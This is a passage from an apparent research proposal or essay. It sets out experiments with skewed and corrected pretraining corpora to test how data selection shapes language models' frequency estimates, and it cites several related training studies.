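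Two more corpora would show what can correct the skew. The first would add a single page with the true figures to the skewed accounts, to test whether a statistic can outweigh thousands of stories. The second would add remarks that people seldom write up routine projects, to test whether a model can learn about this selection and allow for it. Giving all the models the same post-training would then show how much of the difference between them remains in a finished assistant.

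No published study seems to have done this with estimates of real or invented frequencies, but several have used parts of the design:

- *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) retrained BERT after changing how often 60 verbs appeared in its corpus. It measured grammatical errors.
- *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) trained small models on artificial text from eight invented periods. The total counts stayed the same, and only the periods in which the text supported each answer changed. A score designed to detect such differences rose in all five repetitions.
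- *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 on about a billion tokens each and changed how evenly the text mentioned different entities, such as countries. It tested how well the models learned to compare them.

These studies show that the experiment is technically feasible, at least with small models. Boser and colleagues' comparison is the closest in purpose, because they measured errors against known outcomes with the failures either hidden or included. But they changed the amount of data as well as the selection, and they did not use text.

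Results from small models may also not hold for large ones. In the colour test, the largest version of GPT-3 matched people's ratings more closely than it matched the word counts, but the smaller versions did not. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the matched experiment at several model sizes, and the largest would be by far the most expensive.
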